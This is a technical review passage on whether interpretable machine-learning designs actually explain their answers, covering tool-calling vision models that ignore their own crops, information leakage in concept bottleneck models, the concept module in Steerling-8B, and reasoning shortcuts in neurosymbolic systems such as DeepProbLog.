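Wan and colleagues then trained the vision networks inside the programs, using only the final answers. Instead of passing on the most probable answer at each step, they carry the probabilities through. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the laptop and the chair are plastic, the probability of a final "yes" is

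$$1 - (1-a)(1-b),$$

which has a useful gradient for both. After training, the network gave the correct answer about the laptop a probability of 0.99. But the label "yes" would reward the network equally for wrongly calling the chair plastic, so this method allows reasoning shortcuts. A transfer test gives some reassurance. Networks trained in this way on one dataset gained 4.1 points on another, compared with 1.7 points for ordinary end-to-end training, which suggests that they learned sub-tasks that recur across datasets.

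The programs still reduced accuracy. Without extra training, the vision-language model InternVL1.5 correctly answered 63.2% of questions in the GQA dataset when given them directly, but 56.3% when used as a module in VisProg. Even so, *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026) again presents such programs as explanations that people can understand and use to correct shortcuts.

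### Models that crop images while answering

Many recent models combine the program writer and the vision network. The model receives the whole image, writes some reasoning, and calls a tool that crops and enlarges part of it before answering. Because the model already has the full image, it can answer without using the crops, even though they look like steps in a search for evidence.

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether any crop contained an object from the question, using V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. At least one crop did for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Their own model, which was also rewarded for useful crops during training, produced such crops considerably more often without losing accuracy.

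Even a relevant crop may have no influence on the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the requested crops with random crops from the same image. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V* with the requested crops, 83.8% with random ones, and 83.3% when it answered directly. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6% with random crops. Part of this drop occurred because it detected that the crops were wrong and kept requesting new ones until it reached its limit, but its accuracy remained well below normal when the researchers forced it to answer.

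A finer test looks at one crop at a time. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. Wang and colleagues compute

$$\text{visual evidence gain} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}},$$

with everything before the crop held fixed. For DeepEyes, $g$ rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop, but also by 0.359 after a random one. Most of the increase therefore came from the act of calling the tool, not from what the crop showed.

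Across four models, 34.6% to 72.8% of the runs on V* were what the researchers call "calling without looking", meaning that either no crop made a noticeable difference or the model was almost certain before the first one. In the latter case, the crop might still have mattered if the model had been less sure. The study covers only open models and one tool, so the shares may differ for the strongest commercial systems.

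Models can also rely on a tool when they should not. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which a model already favored the right answer and then received a wrong tool output. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them. In the other 266 it kept the right answer, so the tool output does not explain its answer in those cases.

Code seems to help most when it can replace looking with exact calculation. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave three coding agents visual puzzles that are hard for models without tools. An agent based on Claude Fable 5 solved 43 of 85 (51%), while the best model without tools solved 10.6%. For example, a program can separate regions by brightness and count them with a standard algorithm, and anyone can rerun those steps. Code helped little when no such calculation was available, and all three agents failed every puzzle that required counting tangled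 loops.

*VisualCoding* (2026) tries to identify in advance which inputs a program can be trusted to handle. While building a program, the system checks the substeps and intermediate images to locate failed calculations. It then fits a rule to predict which inputs the program will work on, and uses the program's answer only for those. The rule is based on performance on training examples, so it does not guarantee that every step is correct.

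## Concept bottleneck models

Subramanian and colleagues got their most faithful modules by training some of them on objects that people had labelled. A concept bottleneck model is trained on data in which people have labelled every intermediate step. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern networks. The model first predicts a list of named properties, called concepts, and then computes the answer from the list alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis.

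In symbols, the model computes

$$\hat y = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns the input into one score per concept and $f$ turns the scores into an answer. There is no direct path around the concepts. The labels break with Liu and colleagues' condition of weak supervision, but a wholesale swap like that of the animal classifier would show up at once as errors on them.

The scores are usually continuous, however. A reader may see "bone spur: yes" while $f$ receives a number with many decimals. Many concept bottleneck models therefore have no strictly discrete step.

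### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. One contains 36,369 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had assessed ten features such as bone spurs. Radiologists use the same features to grade severity, here from 0 to 3. The other dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing traits such as wing colour and beak shape.

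The researchers compared three training schemes:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the true concepts. In use, $f$ then receives predicted concepts, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the predictions of $g$.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where $L_Y$ is the error in the answer and $L_C$ the error in the concepts. A small $\lambda$ lets $g$ bend the concepts to improve the answer, and with $\lambda = 0$ the model is an end-to-end network.

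The table gives errors on test data, so lower is better. The X-ray columns show root mean square errors. For the end-to-end network, the concept errors come from linear probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained afterwards to predict the concepts from its internal numbers.

| Training | Severity grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species (%) | Bird attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
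| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the end-to-end network. These results are plausible because radiologists base their grade on the listed features. On birds, only joint training came close to the end-to-end network's accuracy.

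The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint model misidentified 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against several backgrounds in training and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

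### Correcting a concept by hand

The design's main attraction is that a user can correct a predicted concept and get a new answer. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and have $f$ recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

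The benefit of correcting concepts depended on how the model was trained. The independent model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because it had learned $f$ from true concepts. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly worse when it received the true values, which suggests that its scores no longer represented the concepts they were named after. For birds, the sequential and joint models pass unbounded scores to $f$, so there are no obvious values for "yes" and "no". The researchers used the 95th percentile of each score in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Accuracy still rose, but only after they had corrected several groups of attributes.

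None of these corrections came from people working with the model. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would require more careful human studies. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested imperfect correctors, but these were also simulated. Their models classify pictures of fictional robots into two types by body parts such as the mouth and feet. The researchers wrote the rule that determines each robot's type, so they know which concepts matter. With the right seven concepts, a concept bottleneck model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly before any correction and 92.0% after perfect correction, compared with 88% for an end-to-end network.

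A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections. A language model with about the same average accuracy achieved only 11%. Its answers about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were only guesses. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, their results swapped too. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a corrector will help, and this is probably true of human correctors as well.

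### Information in the decimals

Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and $g$ gives "black wings" a score of 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A reader would take both scores to mean that the wings are almost certainly black, but $f$ can learn that a score above 0.95 indicates a raven. The answer then depends on a difference between scores that has nothing to do with whether the wings are black. Corrections can also introduce errors. If a user looks at a crow, confirms that its wings are black and sets the score to 1, the answer changes to *raven*.

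This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it through mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the correct answer. A score leaks information about the task if

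$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

and about another concept $j$ if

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

If the data are half crows and half ravens, the true value of "black wings" is always 1 and provides no information about the species, so $I(C_i;Y) = 0$. The wing score identifies the species, so $I(\hat C_i;Y)$ is 1 bit. If the list also contains "large", which is true of ravens and not of crows, the wing score also reveals that concept. In real models, researchers can only estimate these quantities, because the scores are continuous and some models use a vector for each concept.

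### Yes-or-no concepts

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, so $f$ would receive the same value for the crow and the raven. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that continuous scores can carry information about the task that rounded ones do not. Havasi and colleagues proposed models with rounded, or hard, concepts in 2022. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rounding on the bird photographs by training linear classifiers to recover the species from a model's concept scores, first with the decimals and then without.

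They did this for jointly trained concept bottleneck models and for concept embedding models, which display a score for each concept but pass a longer vector to $f$. They used both the original annotations, which describe each photograph separately, and a version that Koh and colleagues had smoothed by majority vote. For example, if most photographs of crows showed black wings, every crow received the label "black wings" in the smoothed version. The table gives the percentage of birds assigned to the right species.

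| Model | Labels | Model's own answer | From continuous scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept bottleneck | Per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

Rounding removed 5 points of accuracy from one model and 13 from the other when labels were per photograph, but almost nothing when they were per species. With per-species labels, all photographs of a species have the same 112 labels, so a network can recognise the species and look up its attributes without examining features such as wings. It would score 100% on the concepts. The 112 yes-or-no labels are more than enough to encode the species, since eight can distinguish 200 species ($2^8 = 256$). The concepts are then a code for the answer, like the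 word "the" in the positive reviews.

The attributes seem to contain much less information. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the annotated attributes of each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. A model could legitimately do better, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and made mistakes, and because a continuous score can reflect how red a wing is. But the labels for each species match the labels for each photograph only 82% of the time, often because a part is hidden or because males and females differ. A model that matches 95% of the species labels must therefore be predicting some attributes that aren't visible in the photograph.

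To find the source of the extra information, the researchers restricted each score to a small patch of the image. Classifiers identified the species from the scores for 72% of the birds when the network used the whole image, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Very small patches also made the concepts less accurate, so not all of this drop comes from reduced leakage. With 33-pixel patches, joint training, which also trains the scores to help predict the species, raised the figure from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

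Small patches also show where the evidence for a concept lies. When each species had a single set of concept labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the bird's head, which is the best clue to the species. Labelling each photograph separately reduced this effect. In the concept embedding model, blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet blurring that body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would not have noticed what had changed the prediction.

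### Bottlenecks built from random words

Labelling concepts is expensive, so many newer models get their scores from a pretrained network that compares images with text. The developer writes a list of phrases, or has a language model write it, and the pretrained network supplies target scores for how well each phrase fits an image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced the phrases with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with terms from Roman law. The models still correctly classified over 85% of photographs in a test with 100 kinds of object.

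The explanation is short. In many of these models a fixed network turns the image into a vector $h$, a matrix $W_c$ turns $h$ into concept scores, and another matrix $W_f$ turns the scores into an answer. The result is

$$W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c)\, h = W h.$$

With enough concepts, the two steps are equivalent to a single linear classifier on $h$, and the concepts' names don't affect what it can compute. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites earlier studies in which random concepts preserved accuracy once there were nearly as many of them as entries in $h$. At that point the scores are another set of coordinates for the same vector, so a model can recognise cats by their scores for "doors" and "body paint".

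Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear layer before the concept scores, which stops the two matrices from merging. This makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it cannot fully prevent leakage, since the bird models have non-linear first stages and still leak. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and allow only a few concepts at each branch, which leaves less room for a code. Their models match the accuracy of ordinary ones with the same number of concepts and gain less from random words.

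Skirzyński and colleagues exposed this kind of leakage by "correcting" models with the models' own answers. If a model had already predicted that a concept was present, they set it to "present", which erased the original decimals but changed nothing for a reader. In a model trained with concept labels from a pretrained network, this lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 points. Supplying the true values lowered it by 14.7 points, so most of the damage came from erasing the decimals.

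Correcting automatically labelled concepts did similar harm on real photographs. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with automatically labelled concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. Each of these two results comes from a single training run. On images of skin lesions, full correction raised the accuracy of a model with clinicians' concepts from 69.0% to 83.8% and left the model with automatically labelled concepts slightly less accurate than before.

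### Removing leakage or making use of it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards each score for containing the information in its concept, but nothing in it forbids the score to contain more. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. They regard hard concepts as an ad hoc fix and add a penalty instead. If $z_j$ is the score for concept $j$ and $c_j$ its true value, the penalty reduces

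$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information about the input that remains in the score once the true value is known. For yes-or-no concepts this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. These scores are on the unbounded scale, where the probabilities 0.93 and 0.97 correspond to about 2.6 and 3.5. The penalty pulls both towards 3, so the crow and the raven end up with nearly the same score. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

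The penalty compares each score with the label, so it can only be as good as the labels. If all images of a species share the same attribute labels, a network that recognises the species and looks up its attributes would satisfy the penalty perfectly.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the aim itself because concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model that has to identify reptiles without the concept "scales" can't be accurate unless it gets the missing information some other way. For example, when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the robots' foot-shape concept with six specific foot types, leaving out four others, the concept bottleneck model reached only 85.7% accuracy even with every concept corrected. It correctly classified 92% of the robots with listed foot types and 77% of the others.

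Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes that some leakage is benign. Split each concept's representation into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$, and write $R$ for all the remainders together. The leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency, $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$: the remainders contain everything in the input that helps to predict the answer and that the listed concepts miss.
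- Localisation, $I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$: what concept $i$ adds to the prediction beyond the other concepts is in the part that a correction changes. The subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$.

To encourage this, he added a term to the training objective that measures the error in the answer when all concepts have their true values. He tested this on bird identification, using a model with only 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed numbers. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model restricted to the 22 concepts. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the restricted model's, and correcting them also improved its answers. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five entries with the largest weights, nearly as many as two training runs of the restricted model shared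 (4.5).

This shows that the model uses the named concepts much as the restricted model does, but not that they account for its answers. The 500 unnamed numbers also affect the answers directly, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from them. Many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a restricted model's predictions cannot be fully explained either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. A user who wants a more accurate answer and a way to correct it has good reason to prefer the leaky model. The restricted model is better for checking the grounds of a particular answer, because its answers depend only on the named concepts.

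A list of concepts can be complete when rules define the task. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check Sudoku boards, which are valid if each of 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. With these 27 conditions as concepts and a target accuracy of 99%, a concept bottleneck model could decide 79.8% of the boards alone and passed the rest to a human. An end-to-end network could decide only 2.6%. The concept model had the advantage of 27 labels per board in training, but the comparison shows how much concepts can help when they match the structure of the task.

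### When a correct correction does harm

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, do not make corrections safe. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept can increase the model's expected error by any amount.

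Correcting a concept score can make a model's answer wrong. Suppose a model adds a concept score to an unnamed number, and the right total for a certain bird is 1. The concept is present, but the model gives it a score of 0. The model has learned to make up for such errors through the unnamed number, which is 1 for this bird, so the total is right. When a user correctly changes the concept score to 1, the total becomes 2 and the answer is wrong.

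Users will rarely correct every concept, so the researchers also studied the effect of correcting only some. They trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, each with additional unnamed numbers, and corrected the attributes one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, the error was slightly lower after all 50 corrections than before the first. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above its starting level at some point in between.

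Their remedy penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. If $\ell_S$ is the error after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, the added term is the average of

$$\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\ 0)$$

over randomly chosen sets $S$ and further concepts $i$. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 78%. These increases are small averages over many birds, so the high percentages overstate the practical danger. An individual answer can still change for the worse, and a user who corrects three concepts out of fifty cannot tell whether this has happened.

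### A low leakage score from unused concepts

Leakage measures assess the concept scores, not how the model reaches its answer. Skirzyński and colleagues computed two such measures for four designs on the robots with the incomplete list of foot types. One estimates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, and the other does the same for pairs of concepts.

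| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model looks almost perfect, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information. The figures come from a single training run, but the explanation depends on the model's design, not on the exact numbers.

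The difference appears after the first correction, when the energy-based model switches to predicting from its concepts. With automatically labelled concepts, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% after at most one perfect correction per robot. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model's answers depend on its concepts. Saralajew and colleagues test this dependence more directly by comparing a model's accuracy with the accuracy a classifier can reach using the displayed scores. The gap was 15 points for the concept embedding model trained on labels per photograph.

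### Language models with named concepts

The simplest way to put a concept bottleneck around a language model is to have it answer a fixed list of questions, which serve as the concepts, and then apply a rule that turns the answers into a decision. Skirzyński and colleagues describe commercial systems that do this, for example to decide whether a software agent may take its next action. Because the developer writes the rule, a reader can trace how the answers led to the decision, but not how the language model produced each answer.

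The company Guide Labs has built concepts into the language model itself. Its Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, contains a concept module between the main network and the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the score for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, splits exactly into three terms. For a token $y$ at position $t$,

$$\text{score}_t(y) = \underbrace{\sum_i k_{i,t}\, K_i^\top W_y}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_{j,t}\, U_j^\top W_y}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \text{residual}_t(y).$$

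Here $k_{i,t}$ is the strength of known concept $i$ at that position, $K_i$ is the concept's vector, and $W_y$ is the vector of the token. The unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels in training. The residual is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. To explain a passage, the developers add up each concept's contributions over the passage's tokens and rank the concepts by their totals.

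The terms are added together, so anyone can calculate how much a concept contributed to a token's score. This is impossible in a design that feeds its concepts into further layers. The calculation does not establish that a concept means what its name suggests, because the strengths are continuous and their decimals can carry extra information, as the score for black wings can.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the module as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. The formula contradicts this, since the residual bypasses the concepts and the unknown concepts have no given meaning. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the concept module accounts for over 84% of the contribution to each token on text held back from training. If that figure covers both known and unknown concepts, as the description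 suggests, up to 16% bypasses all concepts. The share that bypasses the *named* concepts also includes whatever the unknown ones contribute, which the 84% figure does not separate out. This larger share matters more than the total, because the unnamed part of Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model made the difference between 48% and 73% accuracy.

Guide Labs' company post *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which has the same title as the paper, reports that the module makes the model slightly worse at predicting text, by an amount that does not grow with the model's size. This is encouraging for the design, but a model with a residual and unnamed concepts can keep its performance without relying much on the named ones.

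## Learned symbols combined by fixed logical rules

In a concept bottleneck model, human labels tie each concept to its name. Another family of systems uses no such labels. A network extracts symbols from an image or a text, and a rule that programmers wrote in advance computes the answer from those symbols. The rule has no parameters, so it can't adapt to swapped symbols as the second stage of the animal classifier did. In the strictest of these designs, the answer depends only on the symbols. If that were enough to give the symbols their intended meaning, these networks would learn that meaning.

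### Two digits and their sum

The standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (2018), which introduced a programming language of that name for combining neural networks with logical rules. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the only label is the sum. An image of a 3 and an image of a 5, for instance, come with the label 8. A longer account, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), writes the rule in one line:

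`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2`

Here `digit` is the network, which gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all digit pairs with that sum. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities for the two images,

$$p(8 \mid x) = \sum_{d=0}^{8} p_1(d)\, p_2(8-d).$$

This sum is smooth, so gradient descent can train the network without sampling. The system learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that sorted image pairs directly into the 19 possible sums. It only had to recognise ten digits, whereas the ordinary network had to learn a hundred pairs of digits.

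The formula gives the answer 8 a probability of 1 whether the network reads the digits as 3 and 5 or as 1 and 7, as long as it assigns that reading a probability of 1. Training on this example alone therefore does not favor the correct reading.

Most comparisons include two other designs, both described in a survey by Marconato and colleagues. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. The Semantic Loss uses the rule only during training, to penalize symbols that contradict the correct answer. After training, a neural classifier produces the answer, so this design has a direct path and its displayed symbols need not affect the answer.

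### Relabellings that leave every answer unchanged

Let $c$ be the true symbols for an input, $\alpha(c)$ the symbols that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule. A reasoning shortcut is a relabelling $\alpha$ that changes at least some symbols but satisfies

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$$

for every case in the training data.

Exclusive-or gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. It then reads $(1,0)$ as $(0,1)$, which still differ, and $(1,1)$ as $(0,0)$, which still match. The network gets every answer right despite misreading every bit, so seeing more data would not correct the error.

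Addition is safer. Suppose the same network reads each image separately and reports every image of the digit $d$ as $\alpha(d)$. A pair of identical digits has the label $2d$, so a correct answer requires

$$\alpha(d) + \alpha(d) = 2d, \quad\text{hence}\quad \alpha(d) = d.$$

If the training data contain such a pair for every digit, no shortcut remains. A network that processes both images together can get the sums right in many more ways. For example, it can output 5 and 3, or 1 and 7, for a 3 and a 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and the network can map each of them to any of the ten, which allows $10^{10}$ different mappings for that sum alone.

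The argument also fails if the training data lack the right pairs. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two examples, a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. A network trained on them can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding a pair of 5s and a pair with a 5 and a 3 removes every shortcut. To get all four sums right, the network must read 5 correctly because of the pair of 5s, then 4 and 3 because each is paired with a 5, and then 2 because it is paired with a 3.

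*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives a slightly larger example. Four images A, B, C and D show 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints are that A and D add up to 3, B and C add up to 3, and all four digits differ. A and D can be 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order, and B and C take the other two digits in either order. This makes eight valid readings, seven of them wrong. Fixing B as 1 leaves two readings, because A and D can still trade places.

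A rule can allow wrong readings of the symbols even when no two symbols can trade places. The paper gives an example in which three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rule requires each digit to be one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rule, but rotating all three does not, so the readings $(1,2,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$ satisfy it as well as $(0,1,2)$ does.

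The same paper counted valid relabellings on eight benchmarks. It found one shortcut for exclusive-or and 35 for sums of two even or two odd digits. For a benchmark of driving scenes, the count stopped at its limit of 10,000. The automatic repair procedure removed these shortcuts only after it had fixed by hand all 21 symbols that the network produces. The driving count somewhat overstates the problem because it uses a handful of made-up examples, and a full training set would rule out more relabellings.

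Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects to the paper's account of where the shortcuts come from. That account explains them by symmetries of a single set of values shared by all symbols, but in most benchmarks colours, shapes and sizes have different values. Treating these values as one set makes 90.91% of the pairs of solutions on one benchmark look unexplained, while a definition with separate sets explains them all. The objection affects how shortcuts are classified, not whether they exist.

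### Answer scores and symbol scores

Even when a valid relabelling exists, training might still find the intended symbols. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens. They trained each design repeatedly, on data that contained every combination of symbols, until they had 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. On digit addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those with the Semantic Loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut.

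The other task was the exclusive-or of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network received the bits themselves as input, so it only had to copy them, but every model of all three designs learned a shortcut instead.

When the networks had to process each symbol separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. This fits the theory for three bits, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three places turns an odd number of 1s into an even number, so a network that swapped them for every bit would get every answer wrong. Exclusive-or of two bits, however, has a shortcut even when each symbol is processed separately.

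Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. The next table shows results for DeepProbLog models, all of which processed each digit separately. In the first task, training used only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A model can then assign odd values to even digits and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, for example, both equal 12. The driving task uses real scenes, with 21 yes-or-no symbols such as "red light" and four possible actions. Scores are F1, from 0 to 100.

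| Task | Training | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | Answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | With reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | With symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | With varied symbols | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | With labels and varied symbols | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Even or odd pairs | With all three | 95.4 | 96.2 |
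| Three digit pairs | Sum only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three digit pairs | Product only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Three digit pairs | Sum and product | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | With varied symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving | With symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A symbol score of 0.1 is far worse than random guessing among ten digits. These networks can tell the digits apart but give them the wrong names. The other designs also misnamed the digits, even though their answers were more accurate. With the Semantic Loss, answers scored 99.3 and symbols 0.2.

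On real driving scenes, the networks often produced the same combination of symbols for every scene that called for the same action, so the combination was only a code for the answer. Training with labels for the symbols improved the symbols but made the answers about three points worse. Labeling errors were part of the problem, because annotators had often marked the symbols needed for a left turn as absent when they were present.

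Wrong symbols become dangerous when someone changes the rule that uses them. In an example by Marconato and colleagues, a car's network labels pedestrians as red lights, but the car still stops correctly in every training scene. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance drives on when people are in the road. The displayed steps are misleading even in the original car, which stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light. The rule did use "red light" to reach its answer, so changing the symbol by hand confirms that the answer depends on it but doesn't reveal that the symbol is wrong.

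Learned symbols are much more reliable when the data is complete and the model uses one shared digit reader. Xu trained such models on digit arithmetic and checked 40,000 results. In 94 of them the symbols were wrong but the answer was right. All 94 involved multiplication by zero, where misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as zero had, all such errors involved 7 instead. Ordinary misreadings would account for about two thirds of these errors, so training itself added only a few.

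### When answers determine the symbols

Marconato and colleagues present an impossibility result by Yang and colleagues about how far answers can settle the meaning of symbols in general. It starts from the number of symbol combinations that an answer rules out. Suppose a car has three yes-or-no symbols, for a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, which makes eight combinations. The car may go in only one of them and must stop in the other seven, so "go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the training scenes have each label, an answer rules out four combinations on average.

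If the average is below $|\mathcal{C}| - 1$ (seven here), where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of combinations, a network can have no error in its answers but unlimited error in its symbols. The theorem measures symbol error by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the true symbols, so the error grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. More data do not help. The theorem applies unless every answer fits exactly one combination, as when the answer to two bits is $2c_1 + c_2$. In that case the answer determines the symbols, so training on answers is the same as training on symbol labels.

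This sounds more hopeless than it is. The theorem assumes that the network can learn any mapping from inputs to symbols, and it proves that a bad network exists, not that training will find one. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth obtained a positive result in 2023 for networks that read $k$ parts of an input separately with the same function. They require that $k$ copies of one symbol never give the same answer as $k$ copies of another. Addition meets this condition, because $d + d$ is different for every $d$, and exclusive-or of two bits does not. When it holds, and the error in the answers $R_Y$ becomes small, the error in the symbols $R_C$ satisfies

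$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big).$$

For two digits, reducing this bound tenfold requires reducing wrong answers a hundredfold. Addition should do better than the bound, because misreading only one of the two digits always changes the sum.

Bortolotti and colleagues also proved, in a result that appears in the survey, that any model that fits the answers perfectly has the intended symbols if two conditions hold. First, the rule and the training data must leave no shortcut in which each symbol has one fixed wrong reading. Second, the model must not be able to make an answer more certain by splitting its probability between symbols that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets this second condition. Developers can therefore, in principle, check a task before training, but in practice the check is hard for large tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*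 proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### What the remedies cost

Where possible, processing each object separately is the easiest remedy, because it needs no labels and makes the network smaller. It is simple when two digits come in separate images, but a street scene must first go through an object detector, which introduces its own errors.

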